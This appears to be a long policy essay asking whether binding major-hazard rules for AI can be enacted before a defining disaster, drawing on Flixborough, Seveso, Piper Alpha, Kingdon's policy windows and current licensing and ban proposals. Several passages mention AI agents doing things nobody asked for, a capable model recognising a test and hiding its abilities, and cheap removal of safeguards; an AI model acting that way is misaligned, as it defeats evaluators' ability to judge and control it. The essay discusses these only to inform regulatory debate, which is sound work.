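# Whether major-hazard regulation for AI can be built before a defining disaster

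## What a major-hazard regime is and what "before a disaster" means

Major-hazard regulation is the branch of safety law for activities whose accidents are rare but can kill many people at once, such as chemical works, offshore oil platforms and nuclear reactors. Its history is usually told as a series of accidents that each led lawmakers to write new rules: the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England (1974), the toxic release at Seveso in Italy (1976), the fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea (1988) and the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia (1998). Whether that account is accurate, and whether any country had comparable rules in force before an accident of its own, matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because lawmakers are now deciding how much to require of developers, and no AI accident on that scale has yet happened.

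People who work on AI safety have already begun to borrow from older industries, mainly by adopting the safety case, a written demonstration by an operator that it has identified its major hazards and controls them adequately. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a recent group of papers that look to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance for domestic AI rules, and calls the group "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks. That optimism is about the technique. Whether a legislature will make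 it compulsory before a disaster is a political question that cannot be settled by pointing to a good engineering precedent.

Some people think binding rules come only after a disaster, because only a sudden public shock (a "focusing event" in political science) opens the short "policy window" in which a stalled proposal can become law. Others think AI rules must come before any disaster, because the first real one could be too large to learn from. A third group thinks binding rules should wait for evidence, because lawmakers who act before they understand a hazard are likely to regulate the wrong thing.

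### The working parts of a regime

A major-hazard regime is a set of binding rules for such activities, backed by a regulator that can demand evidence of safety and stop the activity. Britain's Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, which followed Flixborough and Seveso and implemented a European directive, are a clear example. In *Major Hazards*, an account from inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator), Williams (1992) reduces the strategy to three steps: find the dangerous sites, make the operator prevent and control accidents there, and limit the harm if one happens.

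A major-hazard regime first identifies sites by how much of a dangerous substance they hold, because no regulator can study every yard that keeps a drum of solvent. The European Communities' *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982) listed dangerous substances and set a threshold for each. The thresholds for the heaviest duties ranged from one kilogram of the dioxin TCDD to 100,000 tonnes of highly flammable liquid in simple storage, meaning storage that is not part of a processing plant. An operator with 10 tonnes of chlorine in simple storage had to take all necessary precautions and be able to prove it to the authorities. At 200 tonnes, the operator also had to send them a full account of the site and its hazards.

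Separate British regulations of 1982 already required operators to notify HSE of sites holding more than set quantities of dangerous substances. Barrell's HSE paper of December 1984, *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, put the number of notified sites at about 1,750. A minister told Parliament that 153 notified installations stored chlorine (Hansard, *Dangerous substances*). The 1984 rules applied in full to a smaller group, the "top tier", which consisted of about 250 sites with large inventories and about 1,000 that held smaller amounts of very toxic, flammable or explosive material.

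The regulators knew that a threshold is only a rough measure of danger. Barrell saw little difference in risk between 24 and 26 tonnes of butane stored in the same way, though the threshold was 25, and wondered whether 1,000 safety cases from the smaller sites were worth the effort. Williams explained that the directive's negotiators deliberately narrowed its scope to save scarce resources, so an accident at a site it did not cover could still harm people off-site.

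The main requirement for top-tier sites was the safety case, which EU law calls a safety report. The *Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1985* (1985), which implemented the same directive, barred a "manufacturer" from undertaking a top-tier activity unless it had sent the government a written report at least three months before starting. "Manufacturer" here means whoever controls the activity. The general term is duty holder, the person or company legally responsible for controlling the hazard. The manufacturer had to revise the report at least every three years, and before any change to the plant that would materially affect what the report described. The government could ask for more information. Sites below the top tier did not have to write a report, but they had to produce evidence at any time that they had identified their major hazards and taken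 adequate steps against them.

HSE did not formally approve these reports. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996), a lecture by the judge who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, explains that the regulator could keep demanding improvements until the information satisfied it. The lecture compares this with two stricter arrangements. A British nuclear operator needs a licence, and under regulations of 1992 an offshore operator needed HSE to formally accept its safety case before it could lawfully run. If the regulator did nothing, a reactor without a licence or a platform without an accepted case stayed shut, but a chemical plant could start up once its operator had sent in its report. All three arrangements let the regulator demand evidence, so all three can form part of a major-hazard regime.

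The remaining duties were meant to limit the harm if prevention failed. The operator had to write an emergency plan for the site, and the local emergency planning authority had to write one for the area around it. The operator also had to tell neighbours at risk from an accident what the hazard was and what to do if an accident happened.

The power to stop the activity came from an older statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under its section on *Prohibition notices*, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can order it to stop until the problem is fixed. The order takes effect at once if the inspector judges the risk imminent, and it can cover an activity that has not yet begun. HSE's *Notices* makes explicit that the order does not require a breach of the law. The milder improvement notice does require one, gives the recipient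 at least 21 days to comply, and is suspended if they appeal. The International Labour Organization's *Convention (No. 174) concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents* (1993) contains much the same set of parts, from threshold quantities to a right to suspend any operation that poses an imminent threat of a major accident.

The regime did not work properly as soon as all its parts were on paper. In *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports*, another HSE paper, Welsh recalls that many early reports under the 1984 rules dismissed severe but improbable accidents as "non credible" and left them out, though the law existed to address these accidents. Other reports assumed that shutdown systems would never fail. Many companies had done better analysis than they submitted, and most reports were satisfactory by the time of the nine-year reviews. Still, the weakness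 was serious, and it has a parallel in AI. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) tend to rely on tests near release to argue that a system is safe to deploy, and include too little about decisions made during its development. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a conclusion its writer had already reached.

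### Laws and promises that fall short of a regime

An enabling act sets general duties and gives government the power to make detailed regulations later. The 1974 Act is the model. It followed the 1972 report of the Robens Committee, which found 30 Acts and some 500 sets of regulations on workplace safety and wanted a single statute of principles above them. Employers had to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and failing to do so was a crime. But the general duties did not require a chemical company to list its worst possible accidents or show anyone how it controlled them, and Cullen saw some merit in the complaint that employers got little guidance on how to carry them out. An enabling act supplies powers that a major-hazard regime can use, but the specific duties do not exist until ministers make the regulations.

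Under a voluntary code, firms promise to follow certain practices, and a regulator cannot punish them merely for breaking the promise. The boundary is not sharp, because Parliament can let courts use an officially approved code as evidence in a criminal trial. Under the 1992 offshore rules, prosecutors could also charge an operator with failing to follow the procedures in its own safety case. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". It therefore matters little who wrote the text. An AI company's safety framework, however rigorous, is a voluntary code if the company can drop it without legal consequence, and something stronger if a statute requires the company to follow it.

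A liability rule makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. The prospect of paying may make a company careful, but no one can bring a claim until someone has been harmed. By contrast, when London's Science Museum was prosecuted, the court held in 1993 that it had exposed the public to risk because the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease *might* have escaped from its cooling tower. Prosecutors did not have to show that it had. A regulator with that kind of rule can act on the possibility of an accident, which is the main reason to have one for hazards whose first serious accident could be the catastrophe.

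### Disasters, warning shots and near misses

A defining disaster is an accident so widely known that the public and lawmakers come to identify the hazard with it. If any fatal accident counted, we would find almost no rules that came before a disaster, because every large industry has killed people. Barrell drew this distinction in a talk to engineers during the week of the Bhopal gas leak. He could assume that his audience knew of the accidents at Manfredonia and Beek, but Seveso had acquired "a notoriety" that carried the town's name into general vocabulary, and he expected the same of Bhopal.

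The death toll does not determine whether an accident counts as a defining disaster. Williams records 14 deaths at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975, and for Seveso a year later lists contaminated land and more than 70,000 dead animals, but no human deaths. Europeans nonetheless speak of the "Seveso directive". But calling an accident defining because a law followed it would make the claim that laws follow defining disasters true by definition, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as press coverage, public inquiries and what politicians said at the time.

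A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, possibly a deadly one, that shows the danger is real but is smaller than the catastrophe people fear. A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have done much more. The ILO treaty defines it as a sudden event that could have become a major accident but for "mitigating effects, actions or systems". A near miss can also be a warning shot, but only for people who hear of it. Under the treaty, employers must report major accidents to the authorities straight away. For near misses, the treaty calls for employers to analyse the event and discuss the lessons with their workers. An industry can therefore have many near misses without lawmakers learning of any of them.

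### Four timings and a test

With these terms in place, "before a disaster" can mean several things. A regime's timing falls under one of four headings:

- *Enacted after a disaster at home.* The country suffers the accident and then legislates. British mining law acquired its rule of two outlets from every seam in this way, two years after the Hartley Colliery accident of 1862.
- *Borrowed after a disaster elsewhere.* A country or industry adopts the regime because of a disaster that happened to another.
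- *Drafted before a disaster but enacted after it.* Officials or experts had worked out the substance of the rules, and the accident supplied the votes or the urgency.
- *In force before any disaster.* The rules bind while the activity has had no defining disaster anywhere. Such a regime is anticipatory.

Only an anticipatory regime directly contradicts the claim that rules need a disaster. A borrowed regime shows only that the disaster can happen elsewhere. Copying another industry's design does not make a regime borrowed. An AI law modeled on the chemical industry's safety case would still be anticipatory if it took effect before any defining AI disaster and no other industry's disaster had prompted it. When a law was drafted before the accident that led to its passage, the accident explains the law's timing but much less of its content. This matters to anyone deciding whether to write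 AI rules that have no prospect of passing this year.

To classify a case, one has to establish which duties were binding at the time of the accident, and on whom. It is seldom enough to know that some rules existed. The 1982 directive excluded nuclear installations, mines and military sites, so it shows nothing about how those were regulated. Duties can also take effect well after a law is made. Under the directive, operators of existing plants had until 8 July 1989 to supply a written safety case giving a full account of their hazards, five years after Britain made its regulations. If a large chlorine store that opened in 1970 had exploded in 1987, the 1984 rules would have been in force. The operator should have had an emergency plan, and an inspector could have demanded evidence of safe operation, but the safety case would not have been due for another two years. Such a case should be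 recorded as an accident that happened when only part of the regime was in force.

The system began working later than even the deadline suggests. HSE had received 331 safety reports by August 1989, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Industrial safety reports* (1991). By December 1991 it had given all 331 an initial evaluation and had found 104 reports satisfactory after full examination, though some of those 104 may have arrived after August 1989.

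Dates show whether a law came after an accident, but not whether the accident caused it. A law passed a year after an accident may exist entirely because of it, or may already have been on its way. Only documents from before the accident, such as committee reports, consultation drafts and failed bills, can show which is true.

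## The view that binding rules come only after a disaster

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the heads of the leading AI companies are more worried in private than in public. At a summit in New Delhi, he said one of them had told him that the best-case scenario was a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because governments would then regulate. NDTV reported the remark in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the wording or ask what the executive meant.

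According to Russell, as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026), each AI chief executive wants to "disarm" but cannot do it alone. Competitors would take the company's place, and investors would remove its leader. Only a rule that bound every company would let them slow down, and the unnamed executive apparently expected no such rule without a catastrophe.

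*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), an essay from the London foreign-affairs think tank Chatham House, makes a more careful version of the argument, that international regimes have rarely emerged from foresight alone. Experts had long understood the risks of nuclear power and of the financial system, but governments acted on them only after Chernobyl in 1986 and the crash of 2008. Agreement on AI looks harder still, because the United States and China are competing for supremacy and neither can trust the other to keep to limits on military uses, while countries such as Britain are relying on AI for growth. The essay argues that a crisis would leave less time for decisions, weaken those who can veto a deal and make coordination look like the solution. Such a crisis might be a freeze in financial markets, or a model failure that showed people had less control than they assumed.

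That argument is about agreements between states, which need the consent of rivals. It is weaker for domestic law, because Congress or Parliament can bind companies operating in its own country without China's consent, although fear of losing the race may also make ministers hesitate. The word "rarely" also allows for exceptions. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987 largely on the basis of atmospheric science, though the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two years earlier had alarmed the public.

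Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told an audience in San Francisco on 3 December 2026 that he hoped a string of AI incidents would get the United States to "wake up", as Bragg reported in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (2026). He does not want lawmakers to wait for such incidents, and in *My open letter to Congress about AI* he urges Congress to make AI its top priority now. In a 2021 blog post that Cuthbertson quoted in *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (2025), the technology writer Mario Herger expected AI safety to get priority only after a much larger shock, an attack in which an AI caused thousands of deaths or robbed a government of hundreds of billions of euros.

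### How an accident turns a proposal into law

The usual explanation of why timing matters so much comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who wanted to know why some subjects suddenly get serious attention while others wait for decades. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on his 247 interviews with people involved in health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s.

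Kingdon argued that three "streams" run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, perhaps because of a worrying statistic or an accident. In the policy stream, specialists circulate, criticise and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A law becomes likely when the three meet, which happens only briefly, in a "policy window". Usually a "policy entrepreneur", as Kingdon called such people, has to join them by presenting an existing proposal as the solution to the current problem.

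Policy windows close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem once they have done something about it, or the event that opened the window may drop out of the news. If no workable proposal is ready by then, the chance is lost.

On this account, AI in 2026 has plenty of proposals and a growing list of problems, but not yet enough political support for binding rules. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, reports that by late September AI companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, while governments were mostly debating, drafting and waiting.

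Part of the reason is that safety rules usually put the costs on a few firms and spread the benefits over everyone. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Suppose a rule costs five companies $200 million a year each and is worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The public gains $3 billion a year and the companies lose $1 billion, so the rule is well worth having. But each company stands to lose $200 million a year and will pay for lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $10. Public pressure is even weaker for rules on major hazards, because the benefit is an accident that does not happen and nobody knows whose life the rule saved.

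In an August 2026 interview quoted by Good Morning America, Gates said that AI executives who are worried in private tell one another to keep quiet, because voicing their concerns is bad for "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise".

A disaster changes these calculations even though the rule's costs stay the same. The people the rule might have saved can now be named, and members of the public who never followed the subject want to know why nobody prevented the deaths. A legislator who could once quietly let a bill die in committee now has to explain that decision publicly. The industry also can no longer credibly claim to have the hazard under control, which was its best argument.

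If Russell is right about the executives, AI only partly fits Wilson's pattern. Companies that would welcome a rule binding their rivals have less reason to fight it, and a disaster might do more to give them an excuse to drop their opposition than to defeat it. But executives' private wishes are poor evidence of what their companies' lobbyists will do, and executives answer to investors who would bear the cost of the rule.

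### What follows disasters in practice

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has tested the part of this view that concerns accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at virtually the same time. The last condition matters because an industry normally learns of its own problems long before its critics do and can decide how to present them, but it loses that advantage when the evening news shows a tanker that has run aground.

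In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He tracked public attention through *New York Times* coverage and congressional attention through testimony at hearings, and examined who testified and what they asked for. Events often pushed a subject up the agenda, but what followed depended heavily on whether an organised group already had a policy to promote.

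The best example of binding rules following a disaster is the US law on oil spills. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over a comprehensive law on liability for spills, largely because members disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months later, after final votes of 360 to 0 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Much of its content predated the spill, including the idea of requiring double hulls, which dated from the 1970s.

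Death tolls alone do not seem to explain when Congress acts on natural disasters. Hurricane Camille killed more than 250 people in 1969, and the San Fernando earthquake killed about 65 in California in 1971. Scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes had long pressed for a federal programme to reduce the damage, and Congress created one in 1977. No comparable group of specialists was pressing for a hurricane programme. Congress passed relief measures after Camille but did not create an equivalent programme for windstorms until 2004.

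Even an event that draws enormous attention can lead to little new law. After two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to require background checks on more sales at gun shows, with the vice president breaking the tie. The measure never became law, and the gun lobby remained as strong as it had been before the massacre. Birkland and Regina Lawrence, who studied the aftermath, concluded that the shooting mainly sped up the use of measures that schools already had.

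These cases show that a disaster is not sufficient for new rules. Birkland's design cannot show whether one is *necessary*, because he started with disasters and looked for what followed. Even if ninety out of a hundred disasters led to no new rules, every major safety law could still have followed a disaster. Testing necessity requires starting with the laws and checking what came before each one.

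Kingdon's theory does not require a disaster either. A new government or the expiry of an old law can open a policy window. In the United States, a scandal rather than any single crash prompted Congress to pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate the campaigner Ralph Nader after he published a book on unsafe cars.

People who hold the disaster view can fairly reply that cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year in 1966, so nobody needed convincing that the hazard existed. A major hazard that has not yet caused an accident has no such death toll, and it is hard to turn a company scandal into a law against a danger most voters think is imaginary. For AI, the more relevant question is therefore whether anything short of a disaster can make a rare danger credible.

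Statistics might substitute for a disaster. The AI Incident Database, which recorded 253 incidents in 2024, exists partly for this purpose, and Cuthbertson reports its founder Sean McGregor's hope that society can learn from the record "without a need for learning from a Pearl Harbor moment". But a count that mixes chatbot failures with car crashes is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. Legislators would then have a more relevant figure to debate. A modelled loss probably wouldn't move them as a real one does, but it could make the benefits of a rule harder to ignore.

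### Having the drafts ready

If the chance to regulate will come suddenly and pass quickly, it makes sense to prepare for it. The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case for this strategy in 1982, writing that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Chatham House draws the same conclusion for AI. It warns that crises often produce some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance, and that the quality depends heavily on the technical and institutional work done beforehand.

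The essay's own example of Chernobyl supports this more strongly than its account suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting nuclear accidents to other countries in 1985. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, negotiators used them as the basis for two treaties, which governments adopted exactly five months later. The accident made governments willing to sign, but writing both treaties from nothing in that time would have been very difficult. The Robens report was published two years before the Flixborough disaster, which raises the same question of how much earlier work contributed to British safety law. Some offshore rules were also drafted but not adopted until after an accident.

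Some binding rules for AI have already been drafted. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published a complete model bill that would have set up a federal agency to license the most dangerous systems and given the government emergency powers to halt them. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Either bill could pass without a disaster or serve as a starting point for legislation after one.

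A bill also needs people who can carry it out. Good Morning America reports that, under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks AI companies to share products for evaluation before a wider release. Congress could make this mandatory within a few weeks if it wanted to, but in that time it could not train a corps of evaluators or agree on what a good safety case for a frontier model contains. Preparation probably does the most good for staff and standards, because they take the longest to build and attract the least opposition before a disaster.

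Governments can also prepare for the emergency itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 study by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examined how the US government might respond to a loss of control over an AI system, the theft of a model, or the use of AI to make biological weapons. This kind of exercise also shows people drafting regulation which powers officials would lack in an emergency.

Somebody has to fund the work of keeping a bill ready for years before it produces any result. A year after the Center for AI Policy released its bill, it was publicly appealing for money to stay open. Draft AI rules also go out of date faster than rules about chlorine, so drafters have to keep revising a text that no legislature has asked for. For example, a bill that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them may miss a model that gets its abilities some other way.

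None of this means that anyone has to wait for a disaster. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published nine months after the essay on deadlock, calls on Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, with the United States and China taking part. If a draft fails this year, its sponsors can propose it again next year, knowing where the opposition lies.

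### When the wrong accident opens the window

The most serious objection to the strategy is that nobody can choose which accident happens. On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747, TWA Flight 800, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Many officials suspected a bomb. By September a presidential commission had recommended tighter airport security, and in October Congress passed a law with new security measures. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. The main rule on making fuel tanks less flammable came in 2008, twelve years after the crash.

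The security measures that followed Flight 800 were reasonable, since bombers had destroyed airliners before, but they were aimed at bombs in luggage rather than hijackings. On 11 September 2001, an automated system for identifying suspicious passengers, which the commission had backed, flagged several of the hijackers. This led only to extra precautions with their checked bags, and the hijackers boarded with their knives.

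AI regulation could easily repeat this pattern. After parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, California passed a law in 2025 requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law is a reasonable response to those deaths, but it doesn't address whether a developer can keep control of a much more capable system. If the defining AI disaster is a criminal attack on a power grid, lawmakers will probably write rules on model access and grid security, and might leave a company's internal use of an unreleased model unregulated.

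The objection is strongest against rules that name a particular technical fix. But much of a major-hazard regime is general. A safety case and a regulator's power to stop the activity would be useful whichever accident prompted them. Drafters can write these parts in advance and leave the specific fixes to later regulations, as in an enabling act.

A general proposal has a drawback, though, because it has to look like a response to the event in the news. A senator can present a licensing law for frontier developers as a response to an AI that escaped its operators' control, but would struggle to present it as a response to fraud by voice-cloning software. Opponents would say, with some justice, that it would not have prevented the fraud. Preparing a version of the bill for each of several kinds of accident reduces this problem but does not remove it, since people with quite different aims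 may have the best-prepared text. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and the act included several surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought and Congress had refused in the 1990s.

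## The view that AI rules must come first

People who want binding AI rules now can accept that disasters help bills pass, but they reject any plan that depends on one. Holly Elmore, who campaigns in the United States for a pause in AI development, wrote *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025) after hearing countless times that "we just have to hope for warning shots". She replied that she would never hope for a disaster, because she is trying to prevent one. Others on her side give more detailed reasons for acting early, and they disagree about what the rules should be.

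### An accident nobody can learn from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. A thinning ozone layer affects everyone, but people can survive it, and a fatal car crash kills only a few. An existential risk is both global and final, because it could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its future.

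People learned to manage most risks by trial and error, changing their habits and laws after car crashes and chemical leaks. Bostrom argued that this fails for existential risks, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Societies would have to foresee the danger and pay for precautions before anything went wrong. One of his examples was a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. It is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

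Bostrom's earliest example of a man-made risk shows that people can assess the danger of a kind of accident that has never happened. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists on the project calculated that it would not. But they were checking their own project in secret, and no outside regulator could have stopped the test.

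The argument is much weaker if smaller AI accidents come before a catastrophic one. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says early writers on AI safety often expected the world to go from apparently fine to lost quite quickly. It finds this less plausible now, partly because AI abilities have developed so unevenly. A system could cause public trouble long before it was able to overpower anyone. An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, goes further, claiming that people cannot build anything capable of annihilating humanity or make a scientific error they could not recover from. Past recoveries cannot establish this, because humanity would have the same record until the first mistake it did not survive.

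### The delay after a disaster

Even a survivable disaster might come too late to start writing rules. Fifteen years passed between the Flixborough explosion and the deadline for Britain's existing chemical plants to produce full safety cases. Chemical plants change slowly enough that rules written after such a long delay still fit them, but AI probably changes too fast for that.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs uncontrolled. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation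 needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take fewer than 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the authorities.

If regulators kept lowering the thresholds, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. Scher and colleagues also want limits in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well, which takes more intrusive measures.

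Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar point about hardware in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Miotti writes that one Taiwanese company makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they draw as much power as small cities. If chips become smaller and more efficient, inspectors will lose these advantages.

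The speed of AI development is a problem for early rules too. Google's head of government affairs, Karan Bhatia, told a conference in Singapore in May 2026 that AI was moving "far too fast for traditional methods of governance", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. Bhatia represents a company that such rules would bind, but the threefold figure supports his claim, because a threshold written into a statute in 2026 would be badly out of date by 2030.

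Legal powers stay useful longer than specific numbers set in rules, and governments that already have such powers can act quickly. Miotti reports that the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to disable both. Officials did not have to wait for Congress, but they had to use a law about foreigners' access to technology instead of one about safety.

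### When politicians are among the victims

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in a 2026 essay, *Warning Shots: A Theory*, that people who expect governments to wait for a disaster are using the wrong comparisons. He says politicians could mostly wait for an accident in other industries because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas a single AI accident could kill everyone, including them. Krueger expects politicians who realise this to take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. He prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have grasped before anyone had detonated one. He thinks politicians are mostly inattentive or misinformed, and that public statements or less harmful incidents can correct that.

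A reader replied in the comments that most people's beliefs are emotional, and change after something visceral happens, not after an abstract prediction. The reader didn't think the event had to be real, and suggested detailed scenarios, films or even a video game. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an everyday example. Its writer knowingly ignored an unhealthy habit until a routine blood test gave a bad result, then changed almost immediately. The essay uses the story to show that people need a warning event, but a personal measurement was enough, without a heart attack, which is rather encouraging for Krueger.

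Some politicians have certainly come to support strict AI rules without a disaster, though they are still far from a majority. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary who used to consider nuclear war the greatest danger calls for a ban. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders suggested one in September 2026, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes bills in Britain and the United States.

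The nuclear comparison also supports Krueger's argument less than it seems to. The governments that understood the bomb early responded by trying to build it. The United States offered to put it under international control only in 1946, after the disasters at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, wrote in an open letter of October 2026 that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Politicians who fear for their own lives may therefore give AI their full attention and still decide that the safest course is to build advanced AI before China does.

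### The industry's own interest

A large accident could also ruin the industry that caused it. A 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, cites an analysis that linked the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. At the Singapore conference, Stuart Russell predicted that after a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster, the public would demand a shutdown and the trillions of dollars invested would be wasted. He was much more pessimistic than the unnamed executive who thought such a disaster would bring regulation.

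Companies could take precautions without a law, but each would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Suppose five companies would each lose $500 billion if an accident closed the industry, and one of them can cut the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points for $80 billion. The precaution is worth $250 billion to the industry but only $50 billion to the company paying for it, so the company has a financial reason to skip it. A rule requiring all five to take such precautions would leave each of them better off.

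The nuclear figures probably overstate the effect of accidents, because American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Three Mile Island also had a federal licence, yet the public still turned against the industry, so regulation protects an industry from a backlash only if it prevents the accident. The argument for making rules first doesn't necessarily lead to strict ones. Just Security recommends expert government evaluators, a central system for reporting incidents and agreed emergency plans, and warns against "heavy-handed regulations".

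### A licence or a ban

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, Bengio called on governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy, report all security incidents, and carry liability insurance. He made the comparison again in the Financial Times, and Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, noted that the White House showed little interest. Russell also favours licensing and cites the same three industries. He would put "the onus on the developer" to provide evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

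Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that regulators should check a system before it is trained, because testing the finished model is not enough. Someone may steal a dangerous model before the company releases it, and a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Users can also retrain a model that has passed its tests, and removing the safeguards may cost as little as $200.

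In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published on the day of Bengio's speech, Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Under his June proposal, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and build an international agreement against it, which members would enforce with export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing. Scher and colleagues drafted a stricter and more detailed treaty. It would restrict research on better algorithms and bar anyone from keeping more than about $500,000 worth of advanced chips outside monitored sites, but people could keep using existing models.

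To grant a licence, a regulator needs to know that one particular system is safe enough, but to justify a ban, a government needs to show that nobody yet knows how to make any system of that kind safe and that letting companies try is too dangerous. Lifting the ban then depends on progress across the whole field. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have had years of success at alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and there is a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, describes a campaign that would also require public support before the ban is lifted, which no developer could demonstrate through a safety case.

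In practice, licensing and a ban could have similar effects. If no developer can show that a superintelligence is safe to train, Bengio's regulator will have to refuse every application. An earlier brief by ControlAI combined three tiers of licences with a prohibition on dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised replication. The choice matters most when the evidence is poor. At the Singapore conference, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the basis for evaluating AI "thin". A licensing office might accept thin evidence from a company that had already spent $50 billion on a data centre, whereas under a ban the company could not apply. But one country can start licensing alone, while a ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue.

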